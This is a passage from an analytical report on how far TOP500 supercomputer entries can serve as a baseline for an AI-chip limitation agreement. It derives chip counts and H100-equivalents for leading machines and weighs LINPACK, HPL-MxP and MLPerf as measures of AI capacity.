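Dongarra's core total must be a slip, because it isn't a multiple of 304. PC Gamer traces the figure of 20,480 nodes to a preprint about a scientific application, and the Institute of Physics Belgrade reports that the machine was being expanded between April and mid-June, so the preprint probably describes LineShine before the expansion was complete. The memory figures support this but don't prove it. The matrix would fill 96% of the memory on 20,480 nodes, leaving very little for anything else, but if Dongarra's gigabytes are the slightly larger binary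 ones, the share falls to 90%, which is tight but possible.

At Dongarra's 256 nodes per cabinet, 92 full cabinets would hold 47,104 processors, or 1,744 more than the entry implies. An operator has good reason to leave some nodes out of a LINPACK run, since a single failure can ruin hours of work. An entry used as a baseline may therefore count only the processors that took part and omit spares and broken ones. A gap of 1,744 H100s would be more than a hundred times the 16 chips that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would let anyone keep outside monitoring.

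The four checks show only that the entry is internally consistent. Someone could invent a machine that passed them by choosing a processor and a number of nodes and calculating the other figures. The result behind China's claim to have a 2-exaflop/s machine came from the machine's own operators, and the compilers did not necessarily contact the site. Jon Peddie Research (2026) therefore overstates the list's role when it writes that the claim needed independent validation and that the list provided it.

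There is other evidence that LineShine exists. Dongarra's report includes photographs and describes large scientific runs on the machine. Fourteen entries for this year's Gordon Bell prizes, which reward outstanding uses of supercomputers, relied on it, and six became finalists. All this would be very hard to fake, so the machine is almost certainly real and about as large as its operators say.

An inspector would still have to establish several things on site. The data file gives the town and the centre's name but no street address. According to Dongarra, the processor's manufacturer is not stated, so the inspector has no named supplier whose delivery records could confirm the figure of 45,360. It is also hard to tell from the category "Research" what the computer does day to day, since its operators say it can train and run AI models as well as simulations.

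### Anonymous, divided and outdated entries

Some entries are less informative than LineShine's because the owners remain anonymous. The tenth-fastest computer in November 2014 was a Cray machine in the United States whose site was listed only as "Government". Such an entry shows that a machine exists in a certain country, but an inspector can't match it to a declared site without help from the manufacturer.

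Near-identical entries also make double counting hard to detect. In June 2019 Lenovo had supplied 173 of the 500 systems, many of them similar clusters at internet and cloud companies. If ten entries have the same hardware, the same score and an owner described only as a service provider, there could be ten clusters, or someone could have counted one cluster twice, and the manufacturer's invoices would show which.

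One installation sometimes has more than one entry. In June, the second phase of the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI ranked 13th and the first phase ranked 239th. Paderborn University's Otus is listed as "GPU only", so its entry leaves out the rest of the machine. Tom's Hardware mentions two systems called Cambridge Zenith at Nos. 67 and 68. Anyone using the list as a baseline would have to decide whether such pairs count as one facility or two, because the choice could change whether they meet a threshold based on cluster size.

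Errors and old figures also remain. The compilers admit in their FAQ that "errors are bound to exist" in the LINPACK results, and ask readers to report them. In the June 2026 highlights from TOP500, El Capitan has a LINPACK score of 1.809 exaflop/s in the main table, but the HPL-MxP table gives it 1.742 exaflop/s and about 300,000 fewer cores. The lower figures seem to be from an earlier run.

Machines can also leave the list abruptly. Japan's Gyoukou ranked fourth in November 2017. It was off the list by June 2018, after a fraud investigation of its maker, PEZY Computing, and the ranking does not show what happened to its chips.

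The ranking does not guarantee that a listed machine is still in use. The compilers welcome reports of entries that are no longer valid, but owners are not required to send them. An anonymous cluster could stay on the list long after its owner had sold the parts, although a famous laboratory's retirement of a computer would almost certainly be noticed. Even a correct entry describes the machine only during its LINPACK run, which for Eagle lasted about 33 minutes, as calculated from its matrix size and speed. Eagle's entry gives the year as 2023, and Microsoft may since have divided the H100s among many customers or moved some of them elsewhere.

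### The effect of having 500 places

A working machine can also drop off the list when faster ones take the places. In November 2020, 1.32 petaflop/s was enough for 500th place (TOP500, 2020). Six years later, it took more than twice that. 翁 (2026) calculates in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the threshold rose by 7.3% between June and November 2026 alone. The slowest machine on the June list had been 475th six months before, so the 25 machines then ranked below it were too slow to stay on the list unless their owners had upgraded them.

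This makes changes in national totals hard to interpret. China had 30 systems in June, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade, and 18 in November, according to Xinhua. Only 27 machines joined the list in November, so only 27 left it, at least 12 of them Chinese. Some may have been scrapped, and others may still be running with the same chips as before.

A checker can often tell whether a machine was removed from the list or became too slow for it by comparing the machine's last score with the new threshold. A machine with 2.7 petaflop/s was fast enough for the June 2026 list but not for the November one, so it would have dropped off automatically. If a machine with 5 petaflop/s disappeared, somebody must have removed it, and an inspector should ask the owner where its chips are now.

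## How to work out the number of chips from an entry

A limit on AI chips requires a count of chips, but TOP500 entries give a number of "cores". In an ordinary processor, a core is a unit that can run a program on its own. Accelerators have no exact equivalent, so the list counts their main internal blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors and AMD calls compute units. An Nvidia H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors. The Next Platform points out that the published figure adds these units to the cores of the ordinary processors. A cluster with 1,000 H100s would therefore be listed with well over 100,000 cores.

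Anyone who knows how many cores each accelerator chip has can work out the number of these chips in an entry by dividing its accelerator core count by that number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this for TOP500 entries from June 2014 to November 2024 when it built a dataset of AI supercomputers. Most entries with AI chips listed accelerator cores separately. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes the method and how it was tested on machines whose chip counts were already known.

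The data file by Meuer and colleagues gives only the combined total, under the misleading label "number-of-processors". A reader of that file also has to account for the host processors, the ordinary processors that work alongside the accelerators.

### Microsoft's Eagle, step by step

1. Read the hardware line. Eagle's includes "Xeon Platinum 8480C 48C" and "NVIDIA H100", so each host processor has 48 cores.
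2. Find out what is in a node. Eagle's nodes have eight H100s and two host processors.
3. Add up the node's cores as the list counts them. Eight H100s have 8 × 132 = 1,056 units and the two processors have 96 cores, which makes 1,152.
4. Divide the listed total by this number. 2,073,600 / 1,152 is exactly 1,800 nodes.
5. Multiply by the number of accelerators in a node. 1,800 × 8 = 14,400 H100s.

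Microsoft confirmed the answer when Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that the company won its place on the list with 14,400 H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) gives the same figure.

The second step takes the most work, because the hardware line doesn't give the number of accelerators in a node. It is easier when one package contains both an accelerator and an ordinary processor. AMD's MI300A combines 228 compute units with 24 ordinary cores, and Nvidia's GH200 combines an H100-type accelerator with a 72-core processor. Dividing the entry's total core count by the count for one package gives the number of packages.

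| Machine | What is counted together | Cores | Number of groups | AI chips | LINPACK speed per chip (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | One MI300A (228 + 24) | 252 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 40.2 |
| Frontier | Four MI250X (4 × 220) and a 64-core processor | 944 | 9,604 | 38,416 | 35.2 |
| Aurora | Six Intel GPU Max (6 × 128) and two 52-core processors | 872 | 10,624 | 63,744 | 15.9 |
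| JUPITER Booster | One GH200 (132 + 72) | 204 | 23,536 | 23,536 | 42.5 |
| Eagle | Eight H100 (8 × 132) and two 48-core processors | 1,152 | 1,800 | 14,400 | 39.0 |
| CHIE-4 | Eight B200 (8 × 148) and two 56-core processors | 1,296 | 511 | 4,088 | 33.1 |

All six totals divide without a remainder. The number of cores is a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Frontier, for example, has more than four times as many listed cores as Eagle but only 2.7 times as many chips.

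LineShine has no AI chips, only 45,360 ordinary processors. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) gives each processor's double-precision peak as 60.3 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 operations per second). Eagle's Rpeak works out at 58.8 teraflop/s per H100, including the host processors' share. By this measure a LineShine processor is as fast as an H100, but the agreement's definition would determine whether it counts as an AI chip.

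For Frontier, the number depends on the definition of a chip. According to Abraham's *Frontier Architecture Overview*, each MI250X consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) with 110 compute units each, and the operating system treats each die as a GPU. Oak Ridge finds it easier to tell users that a node has eight GPUs. One official could therefore declare 38,416 chips and another 76,832 for the same hardware. The agreement would have to specify whether it counts dies or whole MI250X packages.

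### Checking the result

The figure of 944 cores per node can be checked against Frontier's smaller test system. TOP500's *Frontier TDS* lists 120,832 cores, which is exactly 128 nodes at 944 cores each. That is one full cabinet, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*.

The GH200 figure of 204 can be tested against nine GH200 systems in the June 2026 file and the TOP500 highlights, from JUPITER Booster down to KAIROS, a 64-chip machine in Toulouse. All nine totals are multiples of 204. They are also multiples of 408, so a checker still needs the hardware description to confirm that 204 corresponds to one chip and not half of one.

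The theoretical peak offers another check on the count. Abraham gives each of Frontier's dies a double-precision peak of 26.5 teraflop/s, so the eight in a node provide 212 teraflop/s. The host processor has 64 cores, each doing 16 operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second, which adds 2.048 teraflop/s. Multiplying the node's total of 214.048 teraflop/s by 9,604 nodes gives 2,055,717 teraflop/s, the same as Frontier's listed Rpeak.

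This check isn't always exact, because submitters use different peak speeds for the same chip. Frontier's Rpeak comes to 53.5 teraflop/s per MI250X, but that of its test system, which has the same kind of node and is at the same laboratory, comes to 45.1. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) notes that Rpeak is based on the advertised clock rate, which can differ from the rate at which the hardware actually runs. The check would catch a count that was wrong by a factor of two, but not one wrong by 10%.

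### When the division goes wrong

Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, has 1,824,768 listed cores. Each node has a 32-core host processor and four of Nvidia's A100 chips, in a custom version with 124 units each. That gives 528 cores per node, and the total divides into exactly 3,456 nodes, or 13,824 chips. Using the standard A100's 108 units instead would give 464 cores per node and 3,932.7 nodes. The fraction shows that an assumption is wrong, and rounding it off would overcount the chips by about 1,900.

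Checking the peak speed per chip would not have revealed this mistake. Microsoft's Voyager-EUS2 uses standard A100s, with eight chips and 96 host cores per node (MSPoweruser confirms the 96). TOP500's *Voyager-EUS2* lists 253,440 cores, which works out to 264 nodes and 2,112 chips, each with an Rpeak of 18.7 teraflop/s. The wrong count for Leonardo gives 19.5 teraflop/s per chip, close to Voyager's figure. The correct count gives 22.2, which is higher because Leonardo's custom chip has more working units.

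Variants like this are common because manufacturers often switch off part of a chip so that they can sell it despite small defects. Cozma describes the same practice in LineShine's processor, which has 38 working cores in each group of 40. The model name alone may not identify the right core count, so an inspector should ask for the exact part number.

An exact division supports a chip count but doesn't prove it, because a wrong assumption about the hardware can also produce one by chance. If someone mistook CHIE-4's B200s for H100s, they would calculate 8 × 132 + 112 = 1,168 cores per node. Dividing 662,256 by 1,168 gives exactly 567 nodes, or 4,536 chips, which is 448 too many.

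Even the list's own tables don't count cores consistently. The June 2026 table for HPL-MxP, the companion benchmark, lists Frontier with 8,560,640 cores. That number isn't divisible by 944, but dividing it by 880, the number of accelerator units per node without the host processor, gives 9,728 nodes, or exactly 76 cabinets. Aurora's figure in that table also leaves out the host cores, since dividing 8,159,232 by 768 gives 10,624 nodes, the same as in the main list. El Capitan's figure includes them, so applying one rule to the whole table would give the wrong result for at least one machine.

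### Partial runs, upgrades and spare nodes

An entry can leave out part of a machine, as LineShine's may do. Frontier has the longest paper trail.

TweakTown reported in 2022 that Frontier had 9,408 processors and 37,632 MI250X chips, and gave its TOP500 total as 8,730,112 cores. That total corresponds to 9,248 nodes, so the entry left out 160 nodes. *Frontier Exascale Architecture* (Holmen, 2024), an Oak Ridge training talk, still lists 9,408 nodes. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood counts 9,856 nodes in 77 cabinets.

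| Source | Nodes | MI250X chips |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 entry, 2022 | 9,248* | 36,992* |
| TweakTown, 2022 | 9,408 | 37,632 |
| Holmen, 2024 | 9,408 | 37,632* |
| TOP500 entry, 2026 | 9,604* | 38,416* |
| HPL-MxP table, 2026 | 9,728* | 38,912* |
| Lockwood | 9,856 | 39,424 |

Oak Ridge has probably added nodes since 2022, because the current entry lists more nodes than the whole machine reportedly had then. If Lockwood's count is right, the entry omits 252 nodes with 1,008 chips. Spare or broken nodes could easily account for this difference, which is 2.6% of Frontier, but it is about as many accelerators as a 1-megawatt cluster of H100s would have.

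El Capitan's entry has changed too. A mid-2025 table from HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on memory speed than LINPACK does, lists it with 11,039,616 cores, or 43,808 chips. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reports a new measurement of 1.809 exaflop/s, submitted by the owner, and the entry now implies 45,000 chips. Delivery records would show whether the extra 1,192 chips arrived between the two runs or were already installed but not used in the first.

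JUPITER Booster is harder to interpret because its number of cores did not change. It has had 4,801,344 cores since the June 2025 list, which Parallel.ru reproduces, but its Rmax has risen from 793.4 to 1,000 petaflop/s and its Rpeak from 930 to 1,226 petaflop/s. Most likely, the first run used about three quarters of the machine, but the entry counted all of its cores. However, a lower assumed clock rate would also have reduced Rpeak, and the hardware or software may have improved since.

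A low speed per chip can be a sign of a partial run of this kind. JUPITER's first result works out at 33.7 teraflop/s per GH200, compared with 47.6 on KAIROS. But poor tuning also lowers the speed per chip. Maximus-02, which the cloud company Core42 runs in Buffalo, reached 30.5 teraflop/s per chip in June 2026, while ISEG2 reached 40.5 with the same H200 model. An inspector could reasonably ask Core42 about the difference, but it doesn't by itself show that any chips sat idle.

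The largest discrepancy probably comes from machines that grow without a new submission. Russinovich said in 2024 that Eagle's 14,400 chips had been "just a fraction" of its eventual scale when it joined the list. Microsoft was then installing 72,000 H100s a month, the equivalent of five Eagles. Eagle's TOP500 entry still has its 2023 figures, and TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* shows it in every edition since. For most entries, a checker should treat the calculated count as a minimum and ask the owner for purchase records covering everything installed at the site, including chips that have never run LINPACK.

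### The smallest machine on the list, in chips

Eagle averaged 39 teraflop/s per H100. At that rate, reaching the 2.857 petaflop/s needed for 500th place in November 2026 would take about 73 H100s. These would cost roughly $2.3 million at the 2025 prices used for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

A well-tuned small cluster needs fewer chips. Samsung's SSC-24 Energy Module has 11,200 listed cores, or ten nodes with eight H100s each, and reached 3.82 petaflop/s. That is about 47.8 teraflop/s per chip, so 60 H100s could be enough. Eagle is a worse guide to small machines because it is hard to keep 14,400 chips busy on one problem.

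| Chip | Machine used for the estimate | Speed per chip (teraflop/s) | Chips needed for 500th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SSC-24 Energy Module | 47.8 | 60 |
| H100 | Eagle | 39.0 | 73 |
| GH200 | KAIROS | 47.6 | 60 |
| MI300A | AMD Ouranos | 45.3 | 63 |
| B200 | CHIE-4 | 33.1 | 86 |
| A100 | Voyager-EUS2 | 14.2 | 201 |

Getting onto the list requires more B200s than H100s, even though the B200 is newer and much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. An owner who replaced 80 H100s with 80 B200s would have a stronger AI cluster, but it might no longer qualify for the list.

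The floor has also risen by about a third in less than two and a half years. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) gives it as 2.13 petaflop/s in June 2024 and 2.57 in November 2025. At Eagle's speed per chip, those figures are equivalent to 55 and 66 H100s, compared with 73 now.

How much this matters depends on the threshold in the agreement. A cluster with 50 H100s would have more than three times the institute's limit of 16 but be too slow for the TOP500. One with 72 might also be too slow, but it could complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 operations in under eleven months if training used half of its low-precision capacity. With a limit this low, the list can't be used to find the smaller clusters that exceed it, even if every owner submits a result.

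A cluster at a 1-megawatt threshold would have about 1,000 H100s and reach about 39 petaflop/s at Eagle's performance per chip. ServerNews reports that 50th place in November required 55.81 petaflop/s and 100th place required 22.74, so the cluster would rank between them. If the score needed to make the list kept rising at its recent rate of about 13% a year, the cluster would stay on the list for roughly two decades. Most of the 500 machines would be too small to need declaring.

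Epoch AI's dataset also has a moving threshold. Pilz and colleagues include a machine only if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, so a new machine needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to be included. This makes sense for studying the largest systems of each period, but in a treaty it would mean that whenever one company built a new largest cluster, everyone else could build bigger ones without declaring them.

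## Why a double-precision ranking misstates AI capacity

Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are close together on the TOP500. Eagle reached 561 petaflop/s on LINPACK and Fugaku 442, so Eagle is about 27% faster. At 8-bit precision, Pilz and colleagues give Eagle's peak as 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second and Fugaku's as 4.3 × 10^18, which makes Eagle nearly seven times as fast. Fugaku has only general-purpose processors, while Eagle has H100s, which do most of their work in low precision. A treaty that limited AI capacity by LINPACK score would treat the two machines almost alike.

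### How the speeds parted

For decades, anyone who knew a chip's FP64 speed could make a fair guess at its 32-bit and 16-bit speeds. Most processors got their speed from vector units, and a 512-bit unit can process eight 64-bit numbers, sixteen 32-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit numbers at once. Halving the length of the numbers at most doubled the speed.

This changed when chipmakers added units for multiplying small blocks of numbers, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks involves 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, so the chip spends less time and energy fetching data. Short numbers also need much smaller circuits, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision and a standard 16-bit number has 11, so about 23 16-bit multipliers fit in the space of one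 64-bit multiplier. Meanwhile, AI developers had found that they could train models with short numbers. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers moved from 32 to 16 bits in the late 2010s and have since begun moving to 8.

Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017 with the V100, the chip in Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer. Each of Summit's 4,608 nodes had six V100s and a double-precision (FP64) peak of about 42 teraflop/s, according to *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026). That is about 7 teraflop/s per chip, while Nvidia's specification gives 125 at 16 bits. Summit's total FP64 peak was about 0.19 exaflop/s, roughly a third of Fugaku's 0.54. At 16 bits, Summit's peak was 3.5 exaflop/s and Fugaku's was 2.1. The order of two leading machines already depended on the precision by the time Fugaku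 was built.

LineShine keeps the older ratio between precisions, in which peak speed only doubles each time the number of bits is halved. Dongarra lists the peaks of its LX2 processor as 60.3, 120.6 and 241.2 teraflop/s at 64, 32 and 16 bits. The LX2 has matrix units, and *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) compares it to a combined CPU and GPU without the graphics functions. On HPL-MxP, the companion benchmark that allows low precision, LineShine was 3.6 times as fast as on LINPACK and came fourth. TOP500 attributes this modest gain to the lack of low-precision accelerators. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia B200s, has only a sixteenth of LineShine's LINPACK speed, but it was 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on LINPACK and reached more than 40% of LineShine's HPL-MxP score.

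China has another exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each. Each accelerator peaks at 32.7 teraflop/s in double precision and 470 teraflop/s at 16 bits, for system totals of about 1.5 and 21.2 exaflop/s. CNIS has little more than half of LineShine's double-precision peak but almost twice its 16-bit peak. CNIS would probably rank well below LineShine if China submitted it to the TOP500, even though it is the bigger AI machine.

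### The top ten in H100-equivalents

For a direct comparison, a machine's AI capacity in H100-equivalents is its number of chips times each chip's 16-bit peak, divided by the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 teraflop/s. El Capitan has 45,000 MI300As at 981 teraflop/s each, or about 44,600 H100-equivalents.

The peaks have to exclude "sparsity", a feature that lets a chip skip half the multiplications when half the numbers are zero in a suitable pattern. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 includes sparsity, which doubles it. Comparing that figure with another chip's peak without sparsity would overstate the H100's relative peak by a factor of two.

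Six of the chip counts come from the earlier calculations. Dividing the core totals for the other four gives 13,736 MI300As in HPC7, 13,320 MI250Xs in HPC6, 10,400 GH200s in Alps and 158,976 processors in Fugaku, all without a remainder. *CerebroSim* (2026), about a brain simulator that ran on LineShine, gives some further support for that machine's count by reporting the same number of nodes and processors. The LX2's peak comes from Dongarra, and the other chips' peaks from the manufacturers' specifications.

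| Order by AI capacity | Machine | TOP500 rank | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (teraflop/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aurora | 4 | 63,744 | 839 | 54,100 |
| 2 | El Capitan | 2 | 45,000 | 981 | 44,600 |
| 3 | JUPITER Booster | 5 | 23,536 | 989 | 23,500 |
| 4 | Frontier | 3 | 38,416 | 383 | 14,900 |
| 5 | Eagle | 7 | 14,400 | 989 | 14,400 |
| 6 | HPC7 | 6 | 13,736 | 981 | 13,600 |
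| 7 | LineShine | 1 | 45,360 | 241 | 11,100 |
| 8 | Alps | 10 | 10,400 | 989 | 10,400 |
| 9 | HPC6 | 8 | 13,320 | 383 | 5,200 |
| 10 | Fugaku | 9 | 158,976 | 13.5 | 2,200 |

When the systems are ranked by AI capacity instead of LINPACK speed, LineShine falls from first to seventh, below Eagle, which is about a quarter as fast on LINPACK. CHIE-4 isn't in the TOP500's top ten, but its 4,088 B200s have the AI capacity of about 9,300 H100s, more than HPC6 and Fugaku combined.

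Aurora's first place in H100-equivalents is doubtful. Intel's specification lists an FP64 peak of about 52 teraflop/s for each accelerator, but Aurora's listed Rpeak, minus the host processors' share, works out to about 30 per accelerator. Whoever calculated that Rpeak probably assumed a much lower clock rate. If the 16-bit speed is lower by the same proportion, Aurora has about 31,000 H100-equivalents and El Capitan moves into first place. An agreement that used advertised peaks would need a rule for machines that can't run at the advertised speed.

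The order also depends on which low-precision format the parties choose. Tom's Hardware lists the LX2's peak as 960 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, four times its 16-bit speed. The H100's speed only doubles, to 1,979 trillion. On this measure LineShine has about 22,000 H100-equivalents and ranks fourth, just behind JUPITER Booster. Frontier's MI250X is no faster on 8-bit integers than at 16 bits, so Frontier drops to about 7,400. Developers use 8-bit integers mainly to run trained models, so 16 bits seems better for a limit on training, but a limit on all AI use might need both figures.

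Pilz and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured trends from 2019 to 2025. They used each machine's peak performance at 16 bits, a precision that 92% of the systems in their analysis supported. Using each machine's fastest precision would have overstated the AI capacity of early machines that supported 8 bits, because hardly anyone was training at 8 bits then. They accepted that the 16-bit measure leaves out some of the real gains from shorter numbers. The parties to a treaty would have to revisit such a choice as training methods changed.

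### Chips with little or no double precision

Some new AI machines can't earn a place anywhere on the list, because their chips have hardly any FP64 hardware. This is a larger problem than the order of the top ten. The next table uses Nvidia's and AMD's specifications, again without sparsity. The last column gives the number of chips needed to reach 500th place in November, calculated by dividing the required 2,857 teraflop/s by each chip's FP64 peak. Since LINPACK runs below peak, a real machine would need somewhat more chips.

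| Chip | FP64 peak (teraflop/s) | 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | 16-bit operations per FP64 operation | Chips for 500th place, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 | 43 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 2,500 | 32 | 37 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 | 78 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 | 87 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 | 2,286 |

The B300 is an AI version of Nvidia's B200 with almost all the double precision taken out. Nvidia used the space mainly for faster 4-bit arithmetic. AMD's MI355X is similar to the B300 at 16 bits but more than sixty times as fast in double precision. Lux, a machine with MI355Xs that AMD developed with the U.S. Department of Energy, entered the November list at No. 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). A B300 cluster with the same AI capacity would be far down the list or missing from it.

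The figure of 2,286 B300s leaves out the host processors. Two processors like Eagle's have a combined FP64 peak of about 6 teraflop/s (2 × 48 cores × 2 billion cycles × 32 operations), compared with 10 for the eight B300s in a server. Counting both, about 177 servers with 1,416 B300s would reach 500th place if they ran at peak. Their AI capacity would be about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 200 times the limit for unmonitored clusters in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. A somewhat smaller cluster could not make the list even if its owner submitted it.

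The June TOP500 list ranks a machine at an unnamed "Research Institute" 89th, with 73,728 cores and a score of 23.78 petaflop/s. Each node has H200s and two 48-core host processors. If there are eight H200s per node, the core count implies 64 nodes and 512 H200s. Matching the machine's score would take more than 11,000 B300s, even counting the work done by their host processors.

The earlier estimate that a 1-megawatt cluster would rank between 50th and 100th holds for H100s, but a 1-megawatt cluster of B300s would not make the list. The TOP500's coverage of large clusters therefore depends heavily on which GPU the owner bought.

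Neither Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) nor Amazon's Trainium chips have double-precision units. Software can emulate double precision on a TPU, but the TOP500 would not accept the result. The owner could still run LINPACK on the general-purpose processors that feed data to the TPUs, but the score would not include the TPUs' AI capacity. A full pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs has 9,216 chips, each with an 8-bit peak of about 4,600 teraflop/s. Together they are equivalent to around 21,500 H100s, which is more AI capacity than Frontier has, but none of it can count towards a place on the list.

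An inspector can't treat a low LINPACK score, or none, as evidence that a site has little AI hardware. Compulsory LINPACK reporting would not solve this problem for clusters of TPUs or B300s, because their owners could comply fully and still report almost no double-precision performance.

The TOP500's organisers could accept FP64 emulation, which would raise the scores of some of these chips. Nvidia gives Rubin an emulated FP64 peak of about 200 teraflop/s for matrix multiplication, six times its native speed, so in theory 15 Rubins could reach 500th place, rather than the 87 needed at native speed. But the list would then mix native and emulated scores, and a chip's LINPACK speed would partly depend on how well its emulation software was written.

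Chip designers disagree about how much native double precision scientists will need. TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026) describes a debate, which it traces to the Japanese research institute RIKEN, over whether 8-bit arithmetic with the Ozaki emulation scheme could replace FP64. Joseph George, who runs AMD's AI and supercomputing business, said the company would not give up FP64 in the near term because simulation and other scientific work can't compromise on accuracy. If the supporters of emulation are right, laboratories may also buy chips with little FP64 hardware. Unless the TOP500 changed its rules, it would then start to lose scientific machines, which it currently covers best.

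### HPL-MxP and MLPerf as replacements

HPL-MxP is the obvious alternative, since the TOP500 already publishes its results. It counts operations by the same formula as LINPACK and includes the time spent correcting the low-precision answer, but it uses matrices that can be factored safely without pivoting.

The results are a poor measure of AI capacity, as a comparison with the 16-bit peaks shows:

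| Machine | HPL-MxP score (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Score as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 7.92 | 10.9 | 72% |
| JUPITER Booster | 7.92 | 23.3 | 34% |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 53.5 | 22% |

LineShine and JUPITER Booster are practically tied, although JUPITER has more than twice the peak performance. The faster a chip's matrix units are, the harder it is for memory, the network and the software to keep them busy. AI training has similar difficulties, so the lower scores may be somewhat informative. But a training run communicates differently, and its developers have put far more work into making it efficient, so JUPITER's result doesn't show that it would be only as good as LineShine at training a model.

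HPL-MxP scores also depend on software. TOP500 gives two for Japan's ABCI 3.0, 2.368 and 1.216 exaflop/s, presumably because the operators ran the benchmark at two different precisions. The higher score is 16 times the system's LINPACK result. For JUPITER Booster, whose chips have nearly the same processing hardware, the ratio is only 7.9. El Capitan's ratio is 9.6 in the June table, which divides by an older LINPACK result, and 9.2 in the accompanying news release, which divides by the current one.

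Few owners report HPL-MxP scores. The June highlights list only ten, most of them from public laboratories, and SoftBank and Eni are the only companies on the list.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to actual AI work. Its training tests measure how many minutes a system needs to train a given model to a set accuracy. This is useful to a customer choosing between products because it covers the chips, network and software together. It is awkward for a registry because the time depends on the model, MLCommons replaces old tests with new ones, and adding the minutes from different machines does not give a country's total capacity.

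Companies also choose how much of a cluster to enter. Microsoft's MLPerf result from November 2023 used 10,752 H100s, while the LINPACK run on Eagle in the same month used 14,400. Pilz and colleagues say that neither MLPerf nor HPL-MxP has been widely adopted and that, because submission is voluntary, MLPerf has too little data to analyse trends reliably. They still used MLCommons results as one source for their dataset because submissions describe the hardware. For a baseline, the number and model of chips in an MLPerf submission are more useful than the score.

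Any benchmark would have a more basic problem under a treaty, because an owner close to a legal limit would want a bad result. The rules of LINPACK, HPL-MxP and MLPerf concentrate on preventing exaggeration, since their designers could assume that everyone wanted to score well. An owner could easily lower a score by choosing a matrix that is too small, leaving some settings untuned, or slowing the network. An inspector who suspected this would have to prove that the machine could have done better, probably with help from engineers who work for the owner.

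A chip count is harder to manipulate in that direction. Inspectors can compare the chips in the racks with the declaration and the supplier's invoices, then calculate the theoretical peak off-site from the count. The owner also doesn't have to interrupt paying work to run a benchmark. Pilz and colleagues name that interruption as one reason companies stay off the TOP500.

Theoretical peaks exaggerate what a cluster can do if its network is slow, as they may for Aurora. They also depend on the manufacturer's honesty. This hardly matters for an H100, since thousands of customers have measured its speed, but the LX2's manufacturer isn't named, and few people outside China can test one. A government that made its own chips could publish a low peak to reduce its total. Inspectors could check the stated peak by running their own benchmark on a few randomly chosen chips. This requires a few servers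 for an afternoon, while a full LINPACK run can tie up the whole machine.

### What double precision can tell an inspector

There is still a good argument for recording FP64 speed. An agreement with separate rules for science needs some way to tell simulation machines from AI machines, and a company that only trains language models has no reason to pay for expensive FP64 hardware. Someone who declares 5,000 B300s as a climate computer should have to explain why they bought a chip with such low double-precision speed.

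A low ratio of 16-bit speed to FP64 speed suggests that a chip is meant for simulation, and a very high one suggests that it is meant for AI. The ratio is about 4 for the processors in LineShine and Fugaku, 15 for the H100, 61 for the B200 and 1,800 for the B300. It is undefined for a TPU, which has no FP64 speed.

A limit in the middle of the range would misclassify some systems. If the parties set the limit for a scientific machine at 20, Eagle, a commercial cloud system, would qualify because it uses H100s. Lux, which AMD built with the Department of Energy, would not, because the MI355X has a value of 32. Lowering the limit to 10 would exclude Eagle, but also JUPITER Booster and Alps, which are public research machines with the same generation of Nvidia chip. El Capitan would pass or fail depending on the definition, because AMD gives the MI300A two FP64 peaks. Its value is 16 using the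 peak for vector arithmetic and 8 using the peak for matrix arithmetic, which is twice as high.

A low value also does not mean that a machine is harmless. LineShine has a 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaflop/s. At half that speed, it could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, in about two days. Fugaku would need eleven days. Both machines are plainly built for simulation, but either could break the training limit before a monthly report was due.

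The ratio is therefore more useful for deciding which questions to ask than for granting exemptions. An inspector could treat a low ratio as some support for a claim of scientific use, then check the job records to see what the machine has been running. Calculating the ratio doesn't require a LINPACK result, because anyone can look up both speeds from the exact chip model, which a registry can record. A LINPACK score adds evidence that the FP64 units work at scale and that the owner cared enough to test them, but physics was probably not Microsoft's main reason for running the test on Eagle.

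## Which Chinese systems are missing

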